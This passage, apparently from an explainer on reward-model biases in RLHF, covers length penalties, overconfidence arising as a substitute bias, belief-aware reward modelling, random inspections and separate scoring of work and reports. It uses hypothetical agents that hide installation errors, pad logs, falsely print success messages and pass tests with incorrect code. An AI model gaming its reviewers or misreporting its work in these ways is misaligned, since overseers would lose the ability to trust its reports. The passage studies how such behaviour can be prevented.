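| Thorough | 1,600 | 0.9 | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| Concise | 780 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Nearly empty | 20 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With subtraction, the nearly empty answer scores highest of the three. A weaker penalty would avoid that in this group, but Li and colleagues found that subtraction shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. With multiplication, being short adds almost nothing to the score of an answer that earns almost no task reward. Comparing each answer with its own group also allows for long answers to hard problems, where the whole group tends to be long.

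To choose $\alpha$, they looked for the strongest penalty that would almost never push a top-scoring answer of average length below the group's average reward. When they set $\alpha$ to 1 instead, answers became much shorter but improved little.

They tested the method on two Qwen3 models, which they trained on a reward model's scores and evaluated on two open-ended chat benchmarks.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
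|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard, standard training doubled the length of the larger model's answers, while the rescaled reward left it almost the same. The model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 with standard training and to 92.8 with the rescaled reward, so most of the gain came from the training itself. Compared with standard training, the rescaled reward added 2.2 points and used about 1,165 fewer tokens per answer. On AlpacaEval, standard training made the smaller model's answers nearly three times as long and lowered their score.

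These results show that a model can score well with a reward model without writing longer answers. They don't show whether readers could still tell good answers from bad ones, which matters if some of the missing text was evidence. Li and colleagues warn against cutting too much in safety-critical work, where people may need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

A length penalty can't produce the best agent in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example. With a suspicious reviewer, the verbose log has an apparent performance of 2.5, stopping after Python has 1.5, and installing silently has 0.75. With a small penalty, the verbose log still scores highest. If the penalty takes more than 2 points from each successful verbose installation, stopping scores highest, and true performance falls from 2.5 to 1. Multiplication has the same effect if it cuts the verbose log's score by more than 40%. The reviewer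 still doubts silent work, so once the penalty rules out the verbose log, the agent has no way to get credit for installing NumPy.

### Penalising length step by step

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found length bias in these models too. The researchers lengthened steps without changing the mathematics, either by repeating text or by having a language model write a wordier version, and the longer steps tended to score higher.

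The correction uses two networks. The first scores each step of a solution, and the second receives the same step with random noise added, which blurs its meaning but leaves cruder features such as length. Training pushes the first network's scores to have no correlation with length and the second network's output to have a strong one. Training also uses labels that mark each step as right or wrong, so that the scores still reflect correctness. When scoring new solutions, the method subtracts from the first network's score both an adjustment based on the second network and a fixed penalty per token.

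The researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and used the step scores to pick one.

| Correction | Correct choices | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495.1 |
| Two networks trained together, no penalty | 48.2% | 494.9 |
| Two networks trained together, with penalty | 49.2% | 313.2 |

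(Another of the paper's tables gives 43.2% for the penalty alone, but the average printed beside it fits 44.8%.)

The penalty on its own made the chosen solutions shorter but no more accurate. Training the two networks together produced most of the gain in accuracy, and adding the penalty then produced most of the shortening. But when a weaker model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, wrote the solutions, the full method raised accuracy only from 37.0% to 37.2%. The method also needs a label for every training step, which is feasible for competition maths but much harder for an agent's account of four hours' work.

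### When another bias takes over

A model that can no longer gain reward from length may gain it from some other feature that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with the same reward model that Li and colleagues used. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty that subtracted reward for each token, tested three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times.

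| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, where it had to answer in its own words. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

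Lamparth and colleagues point out that expressions of doubt take up tokens, and that reward models tend to favour confidence, as Fein and colleagues had found in earlier tests. Training with a length penalty can therefore discourage phrases like "I'm not sure" in two ways, so this remedy for overjustification can push the model towards deceptive inflation.

However, accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. The penalty may also have done a simpler kind of harm by removing words that helped the model reach the right answer. Lamparth and colleagues call it *overcorrection* when quality falls and no other bias grows. They call it *bias substitution* when quality fails to improve and another bias changes, though a single run can involve some of each.

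The experiment also doesn't show that the multiplicative method has this problem, because Li and colleagues trained different models and used a different kind of penalty. But they didn't report confidence or factual accuracy for their chat models, so their results can't rule the problem out.

Developers could easily miss a substitution, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Suppose the corrected model no longer rewards length but still rewards sounding certain, and a developer uses it to train two chatbots. The first usually sounds certain when it is right, so the training makes it more accurate, while the second mostly sounds certain when it is guessing, so the training makes it worse. The reward model would get the same score in both cases if the developer tested it on a fixed set of answers that neither chatbot wrote.

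Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the model's behaviour before training. The corrections succeed in one case, succeed with a side effect in another, and fail in the other two, yet every possible score on the fixed test set is the same in all four. Even knowing the true quality of each test answer doesn't help tell the cases apart. To do that, one can train a model on the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose among the model's answers, and then measure the output.

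A survey of 30 published corrections found that none fully met its standard of evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved the trained model's measured quality, but their developers hadn't tracked enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen had no measurement of how the trained model's quality changed.

They recommend testing at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. They include sycophancy partly because it can make responses shorter. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, and whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no clear effect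 on sycophancy.

A developer testing a remedy for displays of effort should count citations, test files and claims to have checked the work, as well as measuring the length of the prose, since an agent could replace long prose with any of them. The test still can't rule out substitutes that the developer didn't think to count.

### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

Another approach changes how the reward model interprets the votes and leaves the agent's output alone. Emmons gave Filan the example of a person who likes red but whose screen swaps red and blue. Ordinary RLHF would infer from their votes that they like blue, while a system that accounted for the swap would infer that they like red.

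Lang and colleagues applied this idea to their installation examples. Their belief-aware version of RLHF takes the reviewer's beliefs as an input and searches for values that would lead someone with those beliefs to cast the observed votes.

Votes show only differences in value, so the calculation for the NumPy example, with a trust in silence of 0.1, sets the value of doing nothing to 0.

1. Trying to install NumPy before Python always fails, and the log shows the error. The votes put this at −1, so a failed attempt loses 1 point.
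2. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy also leaves an error in the log. The votes put this at 0. Without the failed attempt it would be worth 1, which is therefore the value of stopping after Python.
3. The votes put a log that mentions only Python at 1.5. The reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a silent success and a 90% chance that the agent stopped, so the value $x$ of a silent success satisfies $0.1x+0.9\times1=1.5$, which gives $x=6$.

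The reviewer never valued a log of a silent success at more than 1.5, but the votes contain enough information to recover its true value. The next table compares the two versions of RLHF in the four settings the researchers tested.

| Example and setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
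| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Attempts it openly | Stops after the driver | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Stops after Python | Installs silently | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Uses the verbose log | Installs silently | Yes |

The first CUDA case fails because different events leave the same log and the votes can't separate their values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the votes determine only their average. If the reviewer thinks them equally likely, the votes fit just as well with a value of 1 for success without hiding errors and 21 for success with it. An agent trained on those values would hide errors.

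The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. They also constructed an example in which some values that fit the votes lead to a worse agent than ordinary RLHF would produce. In the two NumPy cases the votes do determine the values, so those cases are better evidence for the method than the overall count of three successes out of four.

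### How accurate the beliefs have to be

The belief-aware method requires knowing what the reviewer would conclude from each log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the votes determine the inferred values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in those values, though how small depends on the example.

In the NumPy example, let $b$ be the reviewer's real trust in silence and $\hat b$ the developer's estimate of it. Repeating the third step above gives

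$$\text{inferred value of a silent success}=1+\frac{5b}{\hat b}$$

With the right estimate, the inferred value is 6. A success with the verbose log is worth 5, so training returns to the verbose log if the inferred value falls below 5, which happens when $\hat b$ is more than 25% too high. For example, a developer who estimates the reviewer's trust at 0.13 when it is 0.10 gets an inferred value of about 4.8.

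The same mistake can't happen with a trusting reviewer. If $b$ is 0.9, the highest possible estimate is 1, which gives an inferred value of 5.5. The correction is therefore most sensitive to error with suspicious reviewers, whose doubts are also what give the agent a reason to write the verbose log. Noise in the votes has a similar effect. At a trust of 0.1, an error of 0.1 points in the value of the Python-only log becomes a full point in the value of a silent success.

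Beliefs also differ between reviewers. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only beliefs about features that affect the work's value, such as whether the package works. Emmons proposed a simple experiment to Filan as a first step, but gave no results. A language model would read what the reviewer saw and predict what they would conclude, and developers would add that prediction to the reward model's training data.

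Even a perfect correction leaves the reviewer uninformed. The belief-aware agent installs NumPy silently, so its reviewer still values a success at 1.5 when it is worth 6. Given a choice between the two trained agents, a reviewer with those beliefs would pick the one with the verbose log.

### Keeping the good outcome and dropping the display

This method includes Emmons's idea of learning what each state is worth instead of only ranking whole trajectories. In the cleaning example, suppose the parents have seen two kinds of afternoon from start to finish. An afternoon when the child cleans and takes detours with his broom is worth 8, and one when he takes the same detours without cleaning is worth −2. The detours are therefore worth −2 and the cleaning 10. Cleaning by the shortest route should then be worth 10, even if the parents have never seen him do it.

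But the parents also vote on afternoons they didn't see, and those votes give the shortest route a value of 4. A reward model that treats every vote as accurate will assign the route a value between 4 and 10. To avoid this, it would need data showing that the lower value came from guesswork.

That is why, in the NumPy simulations, only the belief-aware version dropped the verbose log, although both versions learned a value for each state.

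### Letting the reviewer see more

If reviewers doubt work they can't see, a developer can make it easier to see. Suppose NumPy's installer printed one short line after every successful installation, and reading it took no effort. The installation would then look as good to the reviewer as it actually is.

| Policy | True performance | Apparent performance, trust 0.1 | Apparent performance, trust 0.9 |
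|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the short message | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Install with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The agent prefers the short message to the verbose log at every level of trust, because the short message provides the same proof without bothering the reviewer. Even if the short message did bother the reviewer, the agent would still prefer it as long as the log bothered the reviewer more.

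Stopping can still look better than installing if the reviewer hasn't adjusted to the new message, as long as their trust in silence is above 0.4. But a reviewer who knows that every success prints a line has no reason to assume success when the line is missing. Their trust in silence should then fall to zero, so that stopping looks worth 1, its true value.

The message has to come from the installer. An agent that could print "NumPy installed" without installing it would look worth 6 on every attempt but actually be worth 1, and training would select it over everything else in the table. A record of every command and whether it succeeded, kept where the agent can't edit it, would prevent this. It would also solve the CUDA example, because the reviewer could then tell an honest stop from a hidden failure, and training would select the best policy whatever the chance of success.

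For real agents, Emmons suggested tools that let reviewers investigate what an agent did on a computer or on the internet. He thought it possible to weigh the money developers would spend building them and the time reviewers would spend using them against the improvement in the agent. Filan added that the relevance of the information matters, not the amount. A single fact about whether a robot did serious harm could completely change a reviewer's verdict, while the exact shade of its arm wouldn't help anyone judge its work. Similarly, a record of commands can show that a program ran without showing that its output was right.

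### Mixing cheap and costly reviews

Fully inspecting every attempt is usually too expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap reviews with fewer costly ones. They refer to *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), by Mallen and Belrose, for finding the best trade-off.

The result depends heavily on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose reviewers give scores instead of votes and fully inspect a share $q$ of attempts. If the developer averages all the scores, the suspicious reviewer's rating of the silent installation rises from 0.75 to $0.75+2.25q$. This exceeds the verbose log's 2.5 only when $q$ is above 78%, so the verbose log would still score higher if reviewers inspected half of the attempts.

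The developer can instead use random inspections to correct the initial scores. If an attempt is inspected, the developer adds to its initial score the difference between the full score and the initial one, divided by $q$, the probability of inspection. With one attempt in ten inspected, a silent success scores 1.5 nine times out of ten and $1.5+4.5/0.1=46.5$ the other time. The average is 6, its true value.

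That average is correct however few attempts the developer inspects, but with few inspections the scores are very noisy. An agent would need many attempts to learn from rewards that jump between 1.5 and 46.5, so the budget for full reviews determines how quickly it can learn that silent work is rewarded. The method also works only if inspections reveal the truth and the agent can't tell which attempts reviewers will inspect.

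### Scoring the result and the report separately

In ordinary RLHF, a reviewer gives a single judgment of the work and the agent's report on it, so a more convincing report can make up for worse work. A developer could prevent this by scoring the two separately. Tests or inspections would determine the score for the work. The report's score would rise with its accuracy and fall with the time it takes to read, but the report couldn't raise the score for the work.

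Scoring can reward accuracy without rewarding persuasion. Suppose an agent must state the probability that its work is correct, and a test then shows whether it is. The agent loses the square of the difference between its stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the work is correct and 0 if not. If the agent is 70% sure, it loses 0.21 points on average by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so it does best by reporting its actual confidence.

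Checking only the final answer isn't enough to keep a model's work short. Li and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, on maths problems where a program checked the final answer. The table compares an ordinary reward for correct answers with the rescaled reward on MATH500 and the harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
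|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 3,994 | 52.4% | 13,213 |
| Reward for correct answers | 92.1% | 5,006 | 57.1% | 11,079 |
| Same reward, rescaled by length | 94.0% | 1,764 | 60.1% | 7,923 |

With the ordinary reward, the model used about 1,000 more tokens per problem on MATH500 but was no more accurate. With a length penalty, it used fewer tokens and solved more problems.

With the rescaled reward, this model used fewer tokens on programming tasks but scored slightly lower on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, at 41.6 compared with 42.4 for ordinary training. These experiments only partially test separate scoring, because they penalized the length of the model's working and did not measure whether a report helped its reader.

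How well separate scores work also depends on how much of the result the checks cover. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a reward for passing two simple tests produced code that reviewers approved more often but that was no more likely to be correct. An agent whose report is scored separately could likewise write incorrect code that passes the tests, then truthfully report that the tests had passed.

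No program can check the results of much of what people ask agents to do, such as writing a research plan or advising on a purchase. If the same reviewer reads the agent's report and then scores both the work and the report, a persuasive report can raise both scores, and training again rewards apparent performance. Instead, one reviewer could judge the work without seeing the report, while another checks the report's claims against the record. In the same way, a parent who only inspects the house would give a child no credit for his detours with the broom. But that parent might miss a problem that an honest account would have revealed, such as a broken vase at the back of a cupboard.
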